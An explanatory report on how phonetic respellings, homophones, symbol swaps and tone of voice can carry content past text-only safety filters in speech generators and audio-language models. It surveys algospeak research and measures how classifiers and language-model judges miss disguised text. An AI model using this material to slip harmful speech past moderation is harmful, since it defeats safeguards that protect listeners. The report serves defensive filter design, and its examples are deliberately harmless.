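# Phonetic and Cross-Modal Evasion of Text-Based Safety Filters in Speech Generation

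## How text becomes speech and where a filter can act

Speech generation is the production of a spoken voice by software. Its classic form is text-to-speech (TTS), which reads written text aloud. Audiobook publishers and game studios use it, and so do people who have lost their own voice to illness. Newer systems can also hold a spoken conversation. A safety filter is a program that blocks requests or outputs that break a provider's rules. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, a paper on filtering audio, point out that most existing filter models handle only text. Listeners receive sound, though, and the text goes through a good deal of processing to become sound.

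### From letters to a waveform

*A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (Tan, Qin and colleagues, 2021) describes the stages of a traditional TTS engine in order, starting with text normalisation. In this stage, the engine rewrites items such as numbers and abbreviations as the words a speaker would say, so "1989" becomes "nineteen eighty nine" and "Jan. 24" becomes "January twenty-fourth". The spoken words then differ from the written input, so a filter that searches the input for "twenty" finds nothing in "Jan. 24".

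The next step, grapheme-to-phoneme conversion, turns spelling into a sequence of phonemes. A phoneme is the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another in a language, like the first sounds of "bay" and "day". The word "speech" becomes [s p iy ch] in ARPAbet, an alphabet for American English sounds that uses ordinary keyboard letters. Engines usually look words up in a pronunciation dictionary. The CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a free one for English, holds about 134,000 word forms, but many surnames, brand names, slang words and typing errors are missing. For those, the engine needs a model that predicts a pronunciation from the letters. *Deep Voice* (2017), an early TTS system built from neural networks, used its grapheme-to-phoneme model as this kind of fallback.

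That fallback matters to a filter because the engine sounds out unfamiliar spellings, so it pronounces "skool" as "school".

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, call the English mapping from letters to sounds "relatively opaque". The letter c stands for one sound in "cougar" and another in "cell", while the [k] sound is spelled three different ways in "fox", "jackal" and "raccoon". Spanish is much more regular, so the gap between spelling and sound is probably narrower there. A text-to-speech engine also needs context to pronounce some English words. The lecture slides of ÚFAL (2025), a linguistics institute in Prague, give the example of "record", which is pronounced differently as a noun and as a verb, so the engine has to determine the part of speech first.

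The engine then needs prosody, which is the pitch, stress, rhythm and pace of the spoken words. *Deep Voice* predicts a duration for every phoneme and a pitch curve for the whole utterance. Text determines very little of this. Tan and colleagues call this the one-to-many problem, because one sentence corresponds to many possible recordings that differ in pitch, timing, loudness and emphasis. A question mark gives some guidance, but otherwise the engine relies on patterns from its training data or on any style instructions it receives.

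In the last stage, an acoustic model typically produces a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band over time. A second component, the vocoder, converts the spectrogram into a waveform, the sequence of numbers that a loudspeaker turns into sound.

Many current engines merge most of these stages. In the design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Text-to-Speech*, describe, a language model takes in the text plus perhaps three seconds of someone's voice and predicts audio tokens, which are short codes for slices of sound. With ENCODEC, the audio compressor that they use as their example, a second of speech takes 75 slices of eight codes each, or 600 tokens, and a decoder turns those back into a waveform. The text enters as fragments of words, so no phoneme list sits in the middle for a filter to inspect. (Not every engine works this way. Tan and colleagues,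 writing in 2021, thought phonemes necessary for accurate pronunciation in commercial products.)

The voice sample is also an input. VALL-E, the system Jurafsky and Martin use to explain the method, can carry over the sample's emotion and background acoustics as well as the speaker's voice. A text-only filter has no access to any of these.

### Three designs

A dedicated TTS engine speaks the script the user supplies. OpenAI's documentation lists the text, the voice and the output format as the developer's choices, and there is little else to choose. This arrangement is the simplest to filter because the prompt and the script are the same text.

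A second design, which OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* calls a chained pipeline, puts a language model in front of the TTS engine. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software transcribes the user's speech, the language model writes a reply, and the engine reads it aloud. The guide recommends this design to developers who want each stage to be visible, because they can run policy checks on the text and generate speech only once the system has an approved answer. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a chain adds delay, that errors in one stage carry into the next, and that transcription loses the user's tone of voice.

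Those drawbacks are a large part of the case for audio-language models, which are large models that take in and produce both text and sound. Some of the models that Arora and colleagues survey produce speech codes and no text, while others produce text and speech together, step by step.

The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Alibaba in which one component, the Thinker, writes text and another, the Talker, produces speech. The report presents this separation as a safety advantage because an outside filter can correct the Thinker's text before it reaches the Talker. But the Talker also uses the conversation so far and features of the audio and video input to adapt its loudness and emotion to the situation. It can also have its own system prompt, a standing instruction that sets its speaking style independently of what the Thinker writes. A text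 filter can therefore control the words but leave the delivery unchecked. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) keeps the two-part design and speaks 29 languages and seven Chinese dialects, each with its own relation between spelling and sound.

Some products fall between the designs. OpenAI's GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time while a separate model does the reasoning in the background. A filter that checks the background model's text covers the substance of an answer, but not necessarily the wording the user hears.

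### Where text and sound come apart

"Ice cream" and "I scream" are different texts with the same phonemes, [ay s k r iy m]. A careful speaker distinguishes them with stress and tiny changes in timing, but the difference can vanish in quick speech. Words or phrases that sound the same but are spelled differently are called homophones.

The spelling "lead" has two pronunciations, [l iy d] for the verb meaning "to guide" and [l eh d] for the metal, whose name sounds the same as "led". A filter that compares spellings will treat both meanings of "lead" as one word and "led" as unrelated to either.

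"Nice work" is praise when said warmly and an insult when said with contempt, but the transcript is identical. Arora and colleagues make the same point with sarcasm, since prosody can signal that a speaker means the opposite of the words. For *Seamless*, a speech translation project at Meta, Barrault, Chung and colleagues (2023) interviewed 34 immigrants to the United States who spoke Mandarin or Spanish, and 29 of them wanted a translation system to preserve tone and vocal style. One interviewee worried about saying something sarcastic and having the system get it wrong. The interviews were about translation, but the worry also applies to safety, because speech can convey the wrong message even when the words are right.

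Each of these gaps can hide harm from a filter that reads text.

*Words disguised by spelling.* A prompt can spell a forbidden word in a way that matches nothing on a blocklist, and the engine may still pronounce it correctly. People already respell or replace words in writing because they expect automated moderation, a habit called algospeak.

*Sound patterns that recall a known work.* "Sprinkle, sprinkle, little jar" shares only one word with "Twinkle, twinkle, little star", but almost any English speaker would recognise the source. Much of the effect comes from rhymes and near-rhymes. A near-rhyme shares much of the sound of another word or phrase without matching it exactly, as "green" and "dream" share a vowel but end in different consonants. The nursery rhyme is old enough to be out of copyright, but if a recent, copyrighted song is rewritten in this way, a filter that looks for copied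 lyrics word by word may find no match.

*Harm carried by delivery or voice.* A paralinguistic cue is anything in a voice that carries meaning beyond the words, including prosody, emotion, laughter and sighs. A menacing tone can turn a polite sentence into a threat. The identity of the voice matters too. Kang and colleagues include cloned voices of public figures in their list of audio risks, along with wordless sounds such as gunfire or screams of distress. They also describe harms that depend on voice and words together, such as a false claim in a public figure's voice. Their test set contains only harmful clips that ordinary transcript-based moderation did not flag and that human reviewers judged to break the rules. It shows that such clips exist but not how common they are, because the selection excluded the harmful clips that transcript-based moderation caught.

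### Five points for a check

A filter can miss harmful audio or raise a false alarm by blocking harmless audio. Many filters compute a risk score and block anything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold generally reduces misses but increases false alarms. Kang and colleagues test for false alarms with clips that are easy to misjudge, such as sirens in a film or a lesson that contains sensitive keywords.

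What a filter can work with depends on where it sits and on the design of the system around it.

| Point | Dedicated TTS engine | Language model plus TTS engine | Audio-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact script | A request, before any script exists | A request, often a spoken one |
| Phoneme sequence | Available if the engine has that step | Available if the engine has that step | Usually none; the filter must derive its own from text |
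| Text from the model | None | The full script, before any sound | Model-emitted text, if the model writes any |
| ASR transcript | After synthesis | After synthesis | While the model speaks, or afterwards |
| Waveform | After synthesis | After synthesis | While the model speaks, or afterwards |

A prompt check filters the user's text before any audio exists. It takes little compute and works on the original spelling, which can be a clue because "skool" looks odd in writing but sounds like the ordinary word. In a conversational system, however, the prompt is only a request, so filtering it means predicting the answer. Spoken prompts add uncertainty about the input as well. OpenAI tells developers that a separate ASR model transcribes the user's speech and that they should treat the transcript as "a rough guide" to what the main model took in.

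Once text is converted to phonemes, "skool" and "school" become the same string, so respelling no longer disguises the word. A program can also measure near-rhymes by counting the phonemes two lines share. However, a filter that checks phonemes can raise new false alarms on harmless phrases that sound like forbidden ones. If the filter derives its own phonemes, its pronunciation may also differ from the speech engine's. The phoneme sequence does not record tone of voice, such as contempt or warmth.

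A transcript check acts on a written version of the generated speech, which can come from two places. One is model-emitted text, which some audio-language models produce alongside their speech. Using it requires no separate transcription, and OpenAI's *Realtime* reference states that a transcript always accompanies audio output. However, that transcript may be incomplete. In *Bug Report*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes a shopping assistant whose transcript stopped in mid-sentence while the voice went on for several seconds about cancelling a subscription. The developer counted two or three such cases in about two weeks of testing. This is one person's experience with one set-up, but the system gave no error signal that a filter could have used to detect the missing text. Model-emitted text can also preserve a disguise if the model copies an odd spelling from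 the prompt.

The other source is a separate ASR system that transcribes the finished sound, so its transcript does not depend on the generator's own text. ASR also tends to write familiar sounds as familiar words, which can undo a respelling. However, it can choose the wrong homophone or mishear a word, and it transcribes "nice work" the same way whatever the tone of voice. Transcription also takes time. Qwen3-Omni can in theory begin speaking 234 milliseconds after a request, and it produces sound in 80-millisecond slices, far shorter than most words. A service must either hold the audio until the check is done or accept that the listener will hear some of it first.

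An acoustic check acts on the generated sound without transcribing it. Only at this stage can a filter access tone, voice identity and non-speech sounds, though it may not use them. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two models that take speech as input, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, with pipelines that pass ASR transcripts to a text model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its matching pipeline, and the paper concludes that current models retain paralinguistic information internally but fail to use it. Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its pipeline, so the result may not hold for every design. Still, an audio-language model asked whether a waveform is safe may in effect check only the words.

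## How people respell words to avoid moderation

Algospeak (from "algorithm" and "speak") is language that people disguise to avoid moderation, and it is the best available record of the disguises a speech generator's filter will meet. People write it publicly and unprompted, so linguists can collect real examples. It draws on older habits such as leetspeak, which replaces letters with numbers or symbols that look like them. Most of the research concerns TikTok, a short-video app where automated systems and human moderators review uploads. TikTok publishes rules about topics but no list of forbidden words, so users have to guess which words to avoid.

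### Interviews, word lists and captions

For *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (2023), Klug, Steen and Yurechko interviewed 19 TikTok creators in the United States, Britain and Canada in the summer of 2022. They found participants by compiling 70 known algospeak terms, searching TikTok for them and contacting people who had used one. This method can explain why people use algospeak, but not how common it is. The participants were young and mostly White, a bias the researchers acknowledge. Most participants had received at least one notice from TikTok that a video broke the rules, and some had lost videos or access to their accounts. Klug and colleagues judged all of this content benign. One participant, who posts about books, used an emoji in place of the word "murder" when discussing fiction.

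The creators mostly changed words in captions, hashtags and on-screen text. One said that speaking the actual word was usually fine and that only writing needed algospeak. Others suspected that TikTok scanned audio too, so they spoke their substitutes aloud or whispered the risky word. Merle Willenberg catalogued self-censorship in ten YouTube commentary videos and found that it centred on individual words but also involved other channels of communication.

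*They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (Calhoun and Fawcett, 2023) describes how TikTok creators manipulate sound, word structure, meaning, spelling and gesture, most often for words to do with race, gender and sex. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) lists the seven categories from that analysis: non-letters such as numbers and emoji, altered sounds, new words built from familiar parts, substitute words, deliberate slips of the tongue, respellings, and words modelled on the sound or rhythm of another word.

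An essay by erynn young, *@lgosp3@k* (2024), adds borrowings from other languages and false disclaimers to the catalogue. It also points out that the techniques last longer than the words they produce. Once a platform detects one form, users can make another by the same method, which leaves the platform's blocklist out of date.

The largest count comes from *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026). Zhao collected 200,913 Chinese "movie-recap" videos, in which a narrator retells a film's plot, from 96 YouTube channels. Of these channels, 73 also post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they usually have many more followers. The captions are part of the video image, so Zhao extracted them with image-recognition software. A fine-tuned GPT-4o then picked out possible altered terms, and Zhao checked them by hand to produce a dictionary of 2,067 terms. The dictionary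 covers only Latin letters used in place of Chinese characters, so the counts are a lower bound.

About 80% of the channels altered words, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Even for words about killing, the topic with the highest rate, creators altered just 5.5% of occurrences (about 21,000 of 378,000). Rates are probably lower in other kinds of video, since Zhao chose this genre for its violent and sexual content and its dense captions.

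Some of the altered words were harmless. Creators disguised superlatives and similar terms, such as "most" and "first", about 10,000 times. Zhao attributes this largely to a Chinese advertising law that bans absolute claims, although film summaries aren't advertisements.

The narrators' voices stayed unaltered, so a viewer could read a disguised word while hearing the real one. A speech engine that reads such a caption aloud can also end up saying the real word.

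### What survives being read aloud

For a speech generator, it's more useful to sort algospeak by what a listener hears when the generator reads it aloud than by how the writer made it, as the linguists do.

Homophones and phonetic respellings keep the sound of the original word. In an interview with Yates (2024), *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, Calhoun gives the example of "whyte" for "white". A speech engine should pronounce both as [w ay t], just as it should pronounce "skool" like "school", but a filter that checks the script treats "whyte" as a different word, or perhaps a surname. Checking phonemes, or an ASR transcript of the finished audio, is most useful for this class of respelling.

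Speech may also remove a limit on how heavily writers can disguise words. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes an experiment with seven large language models and 700 English examples of algospeak about COVID-19 misinformation, written at five levels of disguise. As the disguise got heavier, the models detected less but also correctly interpreted less of what the altered terms meant. On social media, that trade-off limits how far a writer can go, because readers have to work out the word. With a phonetic respelling, a speech engine pronounces the text and the listener hears the ordinary word. The experiment involved no speech or human readers, so how much difference this makes is unknown.

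Other respellings change the sound slightly. "Seggs" for "sex" turns [s eh k s] into [s eh g z]. The mouth makes nearly the same movements for both, but the vocal cords vibrate during [g] and [z]. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), a survey of TikTok users, includes "droogs" for "drugs", in which only the vowel changes. A listener can work out either word from context, but a filter that requires an exact phoneme match will miss both.

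Approximate matching is the obvious way to catch respellings, but it introduces errors. "Seggs" is two phonemes away from "sex" but only one away from "eggs", so a filter that counts differences would rate it as closer to "eggs". The filter would have to treat the change from [k] to [g] as a small one, and even then it would flag some harmless words.

Some substitutes are real words that sound similar to the word they replace. Hughes and colleagues report "hydrophobic" for "homophobic", which has the same number of syllables and the same stress. An engine will pronounce "hydrophobic" correctly and ASR will probably transcribe it correctly, but a filter still needs the surrounding sentence to tell whether the speaker is discussing prejudice or water-repellent material.

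It is harder to predict how a speech engine will read symbol swaps. The best-documented example in algospeak is "le$bean", a disguised spelling of "lesbian", which TikTok's text-to-speech feature read aloud as "le dollar bean". Calhoun told Yates that a lesbian couple's video made the phrase popular, and many lesbian TikTok users adopted it as a name for themselves. The engine had produced a new phrase rather than saying "lesbian", and people then learned that phrase as a euphemism.

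The cause was probably the engine's text normalisation, whose effect depends on whether the writer chose a symbol for its sound or its appearance. In "str8", the 8 stands for its sound, so an engine that says "eight" gets close to "straight". In "p0l1ce", an example from Zhao, the digits look like letters. An engine that reads them as numbers will produce gibberish, while one trained on a lot of internet text may say "police".

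Chinese captions show the same split. One creator in Zhao's collection replaced the second character of *jingling* ("elf") with the letter L, whose name a speech engine could easily pronounce. Other creators spell a whole word in Pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese sounds in Latin letters. This keeps the consonants and vowels but usually drops the tones. Tones also distinguish words in Chinese, so the engine has to infer them.

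A filter can't tell from the text alone whether a speech engine will still pronounce the intended word after a symbol swap. It needs the output of the engine's normalisation stage, if there is one, or a transcript of the finished audio. A new version of the engine may also read the same spelling differently, which would make an unchanged filter wrong.

Euphemisms and some emoji don't preserve the sound of the word they replace. Many sex workers on TikTok call themselves accountants, a usage that Hughes and colleagues trace to a comic song from 2020. A speech engine says "accountant" and a transcript of the audio reads "accountant", so the word alone doesn't distinguish this use from the literal one. TikTok users have also written a tooth emoji for "white", which an engine may skip or read as "tooth". According to young, some other emoji work through the sound of their names, so part of the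 hidden word could come back if the engine reads the name out. "LeG BooTy", for LGBT, depends on capital letters, which speech doesn't have.

For this class, checking the sound adds almost nothing to checking the text. The filter needs current usage data and has to process the whole passage. But the stakes are often lower, because a listener who doesn't know the code hears nothing objectionable. A developer who can't handle every class at once should probably start with the respellings that keep the sound, since listeners hear the forbidden word itself.

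### Lawful speech in disguise

Much of the algospeak in these studies disguises speech that breaks no law and, as far as the researchers could tell, no platform rule. This speech includes sex education, jokes and people naming their own identity. The clearest example is "le$bean", which stands for "lesbian", a word that a filter has no reason to block.

Calhoun told Yates that people of all backgrounds censor themselves in this way, but that those who expressed the most fear of suppression came mainly from marginalised groups. Many of the examples in Calhoun and Fawcett's research came from Black, transgender or queer creators. It is harder to tell whether TikTok removes more of their posts because, as Calhoun said, there are no public statistics on its moderation. The creators' accounts agree with one another, but people discuss their experiences online and may be repeating a shared belief.

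Even so, a crude filter could easily produce the pattern they describe. Hughes and colleagues examined a list of more than 700 words that FrontGate Media offered in 2021 for people to add to their own blocklists on sites such as Facebook. Over half of the words referred to sexual acts or associated body parts, including ordinary anatomical terms. A speech generator that blocked every word on that list could not read out a leaflet on breast cancer screening.

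If the builder of such a filter adds every known algospeak term to the list, the filter will block the health educator for the plain word and again for the substitute used to avoid that block. Klug and colleagues found that creators already feel compelled to keep reinventing their vocabulary. One sex educator complained of spending more time "trying to dodge this little community guidelines bot" than making helpful content. Blocking every disguise would repeat the over-removal that led people to use disguises and give them a reason to invent more.

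A fairer rule is to decode the respelling and judge the sentence as if the user had spelled it normally. The filter would then allow "le$bean", since it allows "lesbian", and would block a threat even if one word were respelled. This rule doesn't correct mistakes the filter makes on normally spelled text. If the filter already blocks book reviews for containing the word "murder", it will also block reviews that respell it.

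Some innocent reasons for odd spelling are also particular to speech generators. Someone may paste in a caption they wrote for TikTok to get a voice-over for the same video. Users also respell names to correct an engine's pronunciation. If a filter wrongly blocks a sentence, people who rely on a synthetic voice to speak cannot say it. If the filter relies on ASR, these mistakes may also affect some groups of speakers more than others, because ASR errors can be more frequent for them.

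### The same disguises in abuse

People with bad intentions can use respellings too. Hughes and colleagues warn that people with racist views may use the same emoji and creative spellings that others use to discuss racism, but add that platforms often leave openly racist posts up, so their writers often have little need to disguise them. young warns that algospeak could shield hate speech and threats, but reports encountering no such use during the research.

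That absence is weak evidence, because what researchers find depends on where they look, and some had good reasons to look elsewhere. When Klug and colleagues searched TikTok for people to interview, they excluded videos that showed graphic nudity, violence or extremism. People who disguise abuse are also less likely to agree to discuss it with an academic. A sample built this way will consist mostly of sympathetic users, whatever their true proportion is.

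Studies that start from harmful content find many disguised words. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examines typed chat on Roblox, an online gaming platform with many young users. Most of its profanity examples contain altered spellings, abbreviations or substitute forms. The researchers also read selected users' chat histories and categorized the ways those users tried to evade moderation. Roblox often masks only part of a message, so the researchers could see where its filter had acted. Outsiders can rarely see this on TikTok.

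In 2016, Chancellor and colleagues found that Instagram users varied the spelling of words to avoid restrictions on eating-disorder content. Zhao notes that the communities that did this grew stronger. In a 2022 study cited by Klug and colleagues, Kim, Wohn and Cha examined people who replaced toxic words with small images in the chat on Twitch, a live-streaming site. Researchers have also studied disguised abuse in Chinese, mainly to detect it.

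A filter that ignored disguises would therefore miss real abuse. The over-removal argument shows only that a disguise by itself is poor evidence of harm. None of these studies estimates what share of disguised text is abusive across social media as a whole, and a figure for TikTok wouldn't apply to a speech generator with different users. A service could estimate the share in its own traffic by having people review a random sample of the scripts in which a decoder found an altered word. Until it does, it makes more sense to treat a disguise as a reason to check a script more closely than as a reason to block it.

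### What users believe and what filters do

People use algospeak to disguise the words they think are risky, and they are often guessing. The evidence doesn't support treating a collection of algospeak as a list of the words that platforms' filters block.

Zhao tested this indirectly with Cizhua and Check51, two commercial tools that creators use to check for risky words before posting. Zhao took 5% of the captions, restored the original wording and ran them through both tools. Creators had altered 171 words in this sample, and at least one tool flagged 61 of them (about 36%). The tools produced 947 and 3,116 flags in total, mostly for words the creators had left alone. Neither tool is Douyin's real filter, and Zhao suspects their makers exaggerate risks to seem useful. Still, the words creators thought were forbidden evidently differed from those the tools flagged.

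Douyin disputes much of what users believe about its restrictions. Liang Li, a Douyin vice-president, said that the restrictions apply to e-commerce and not to ordinary users. Li also said it was only a rumour that people must write *mi* ("rice") when they mean money. Douyin also claims that it can moderate sensitive words even after someone has altered them. If these claims are true, many of the disguises in Zhao's collection are unnecessary and ineffective. Creators still kept using them, which Zhao attributes to distrust of the platform.

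Several TikTok creators in the study by Klug and colleagues believed that the platform had shadowbanned them, meaning that it hid their videos from other people without telling the creators. Three others suspected that creators blame shadowbanning when a video simply attracts few viewers, and one of them called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". Calhoun and Fawcett found that self-censorship has spread to posts at little risk of removal, where people use it as a joke or to show political sympathy.

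Clear rules seem to affect what people disguise. In Zhao's collection, 498 videos contained a paid advertisement read out by the narrator. Creators altered fewer words overall in these videos, by about 1.3 percentage points after allowing for caption length and differences between channels. However, they altered 3.0% of superlatives in these videos, compared with 2.2% in other videos that the same channels posted on the same days. The advertising law explicitly names superlatives, so creators took more care where they knew a rule existed and money was at stake. Zhao couldn't explain why they took less care with other topics, and the number of videos is small. Still, a speech service that tells users what it blocks, and why, may receive fewer words disguised unnecessarily.

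All of this research concerns text that people write for one another to read. A TikTok caption has to get past a filter and still make sense to readers, but a speech generator's audience only hears the result. Someone misusing the generator can therefore choose spellings that would baffle a reader, as long as the engine pronounces them as intended, and has little use for emoji. A test set copied from TikTok captions would probably contain too many emoji and too few strange spellings.

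## Checking the prompt by spelling and by sound

The simplest prompt check searches the user's text for forbidden words. More elaborate versions use a trained classifier, a large language model or a comparison of sounds. To keep the examples harmless, suppose a speech service has to block the word "lake".

### Word lists

*NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) describes lists of sensitive words as the earliest and most intuitive way to detect toxic comments in Chinese. A filter using such a list blocks any text that contains an entry. This takes almost no computation, and a moderator can tell which entry caused a block.

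Someone still has to decide what counts as a match. If the blocked word is "lake", a filter that looks for those letters anywhere will also block "flake" and "lakeside". One that matches only whole words will let "lakes" through until someone adds the plural. Both will let "layk" through, although a speech engine will probably pronounce it as "lake".

A word list also doesn't account for how a sentence uses a word. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), which covers misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of English and Hindi written in Latin letters, calls a charged word "necessary but not sufficient" for abuse. The same word may appear in an attack, a quotation or a complaint about the attack, and some groups reclaim insults for themselves. "Necessary" is probably too strong, since people can be abusive without using any word a list would contain.

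### Text classifiers

A text classifier learns from labelled examples to score a whole passage, so in principle it can take context into account. Outsiders can rarely check whether a commercial classifier does, but in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, a machine-learning tool that moderates chat on Twitch. They created channels that only they could see and used bots to post more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments.

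| Comments | Hateful comments caught | Harmless comments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real comments (SBIC) | 19% | 9% |
| Synthetic, designed to fool classifiers (DynaHate) | 41% | 41% |
| Synthetic implicit hate (ToxiGen) | 7% | 2% |
| Real implicit hate (IHC) | 6% | 3% |
| All four datasets | 22% | 16% |

Implicit hate relies on stereotypes and insinuation, usually without slurs, and AutoMod missed up to 94% of it. On DynaHate, AutoMod blocked the same share of harmless comments as hateful ones, so it separated them no better than chance.

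Two further tests suggest that this was because AutoMod behaved much like a word list. The researchers took 110 offensive comments that AutoMod had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur. AutoMod then caught all 110. They also had GPT-4o write harmless sentences, such as educational ones, using 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow empowering uses of sensitive words. Those sentences were difficult by design, so the 9% for real comments is probably a better guide to ordinary chat. Some kinds of small spelling change also cut the share of sensitive phrases AutoMod caught from 100% to 4%.

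This is one product, but Shukla and colleagues cite a study by Hartmann and others, which found that most of the commercial moderation services it tested also missed insinuation and blocked educational content.

Developers can make a classifier more robust by training it on disguised text. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote rules that disguise Korean sentences in five broad ways, one of which changes the spelling but roughly keeps the sound, as "krazy kat" does in English. They report F1, a score that combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are offensive, with recall, the share of offensive texts that the filter flags. A multilingual classifier trained on plain sentences scored 95.06 out of 100 on plain test sentences and 53.66 on disguised ones. When trained on disguised sentences instead, it scored 89.57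 on the disguised test and still scored 96.30 on the plain one.

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 disguised Chinese sentences for *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, using suggestions from a typing tool. Adding a portion of these to the training data raised the F1 score (maximum 1) of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, from 0.653 to 0.876 on disguised sentences. Its score also rose from 0.679 to 0.848 on plain sentences, which suggests that the model had simply been a poor classifier before. BERT, an older and much smaller model, rose only from 0.771 to 0.804 on the disguised sentences.

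In both studies, the researchers disguised the test sentences by the same method as the training sentences, so the scores may not hold for new methods of disguise.

### Language models as judges

A developer can also give a large language model the script and the policy and ask whether the script violates the policy. Shukla and colleagues tried this with seven open-weight models and Twitch's guidelines. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful comments, compared with 24% for AutoMod in the same comparison.

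Disguised text is harder for them. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) presents PCR-ToxiCN, a set of 500 real comments from the Chinese platform RedNote, each containing a word respelled by sound. Half are offensive, and the rest are mostly wordplay or typing errors.

The researchers sort the comments by what replaces the original characters: other Chinese characters (352 comments), Latin letters (87), numerals (32) or a mixture (29). Only 130 of the replacements are perfect homophones. The other 370 differ from the original in a consonant, a vowel or a tone.

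| Model | Offensive comments missed (of 250) | Harmless comments flagged (of 250) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 | 0.597 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 157 | 6 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o, with pronunciation | 125 | 9 | 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 119 | 37 | 0.627 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step-by-step reasoning | 149 | 20 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with pronunciation | 105 | 39 | 0.668 |
| o3-mini | 114 | 19 | 0.672 |

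OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest F1 of all the models tested but missed 114 of the 250 offensive comments. F1 is a poor measure for this set, though. A filter that flagged all 500 comments would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667, almost the same as o3-mini's. Accuracy separates them better, at 73.4% for o3-mini and 50% for flagging everything.

The same problem affects the comparison between near and perfect homophones. The larger Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.710 on near-homophones and only 0.485 on perfect ones, which ought to be easier to decode. F1 tends to rise with the share of offensive comments, and 57% of the near-homophone comments are offensive, compared with 30% of the perfect-homophone comments, so the difference in scores may have little to do with sound.

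Asking GPT-4o and the Qwen models to reason step by step lowered their scores. In one case, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B both reasoned coherently but took a disguised insult for a factual remark about a building sheltered from the wind.

Adding pronunciation to the prompt helped more. Guo and colleagues converted each comment to Pinyin without tone marks and gave GPT-4o both versions. It then missed 16 fewer offensive comments and flagged three more harmless ones, but it still missed half of the offensive comments. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues had dismissed this method after testing it on computer-generated disguises, so the result may depend on how realistic the test data is.

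More recent models are better at decoding, but they vary widely. In *RiskChainBench*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to restore 3,600 synthetic messages disguised with homophones, look-alike characters and stray symbols. GPT-5.6 Sol completely restored 73% of them, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, restored 16%. Complete restoration is a stricter standard than a filter needs, since every character, the message's purpose and the web address it points to must all be right. GPT-5.6 Sol's character error rate was only about 1%. The models recovered between 35% and 95% of the web addresses. GPT-5.2 recovered 73% and GPT-5.4 recovered 95%, so a developer who replaces one version of a judge with another needs to test the new one.

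The models in that experiment had instructions to restore a disguised message, but a filter must first find the disguised message among many ordinary scripts. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected 7,744 Chinese-language reviews from Google Maps, 900 of which contain coded language, often a complaint about the food disguised as praise. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of five models by F1, found 79% of the coded reviews, and 77% of its flags were correct. But the researchers had searched for coded reviews to build this collection. When they read 5,391 restaurant reviews without searching for coded language, they found 19 coded reviews, or 0.35%. If DeepSeek-V3.2 made errors at the same rates on text where coded language is that rare, only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

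Disguising text can cause false alarms as well as misses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Chinese text written with look-alike characters. The substitutions raised the share of harmful text that the models missed by 6.1 percentage points and the share of harmless text that they wrongly flagged by 4.7 points. Look-alike characters may matter less in a speech generator, because the engine may not pronounce them as the intended word.

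### Matching by sound

A phonetic matcher converts both the script and the list of blocked words to phonemes, then compares them directly. "Lake" and "layk" both become [l ey k]. If possible, the matcher should use the speech engine's own grapheme-to-phoneme conversion, because the aim is to predict how that engine will pronounce the script. A word such as "lead" needs an entry for each of its pronunciations.

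The matcher then measures how far apart two phoneme sequences are. The usual measure is edit distance, the lowest total cost of turning one sequence into the other by deleting, inserting and substituting phonemes. Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of turning the first i phonemes of the blocked word into the first j phonemes of the candidate. Then:

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

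The three options are deletion, insertion and substitution. The substitution cost c is 0 if the two phonemes are the same and, in the plain version, 1 if they differ. The program starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, fills in the table row by row and takes the distance from the last cell. Dividing this by the length of the longer sequence gives a normalised distance, from 0 for identical sounds to 1 for sequences with nothing in common.

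*Discovering Lexical Similarity Through Articulatory Feature-based Phonetic Edit Distance* (2020) illustrates edit distance with "fax" and "axe", which are two edits apart in letters but one apart in phonemes ([f ae k s] and [ae k s]).

"Layk" is at distance 0 from "lake". "Rake", "cake", "late" and "like" each differ from "lake" by one phoneme out of three, so their distance is 1/3. A filter that accepts matches at that distance to catch near-rhymes will also flag these four very common words. If the threshold is any lower, three-phoneme words have to match exactly, and the filter will miss "layg" [l ey g], which most listeners would probably hear as a slurred "lake".

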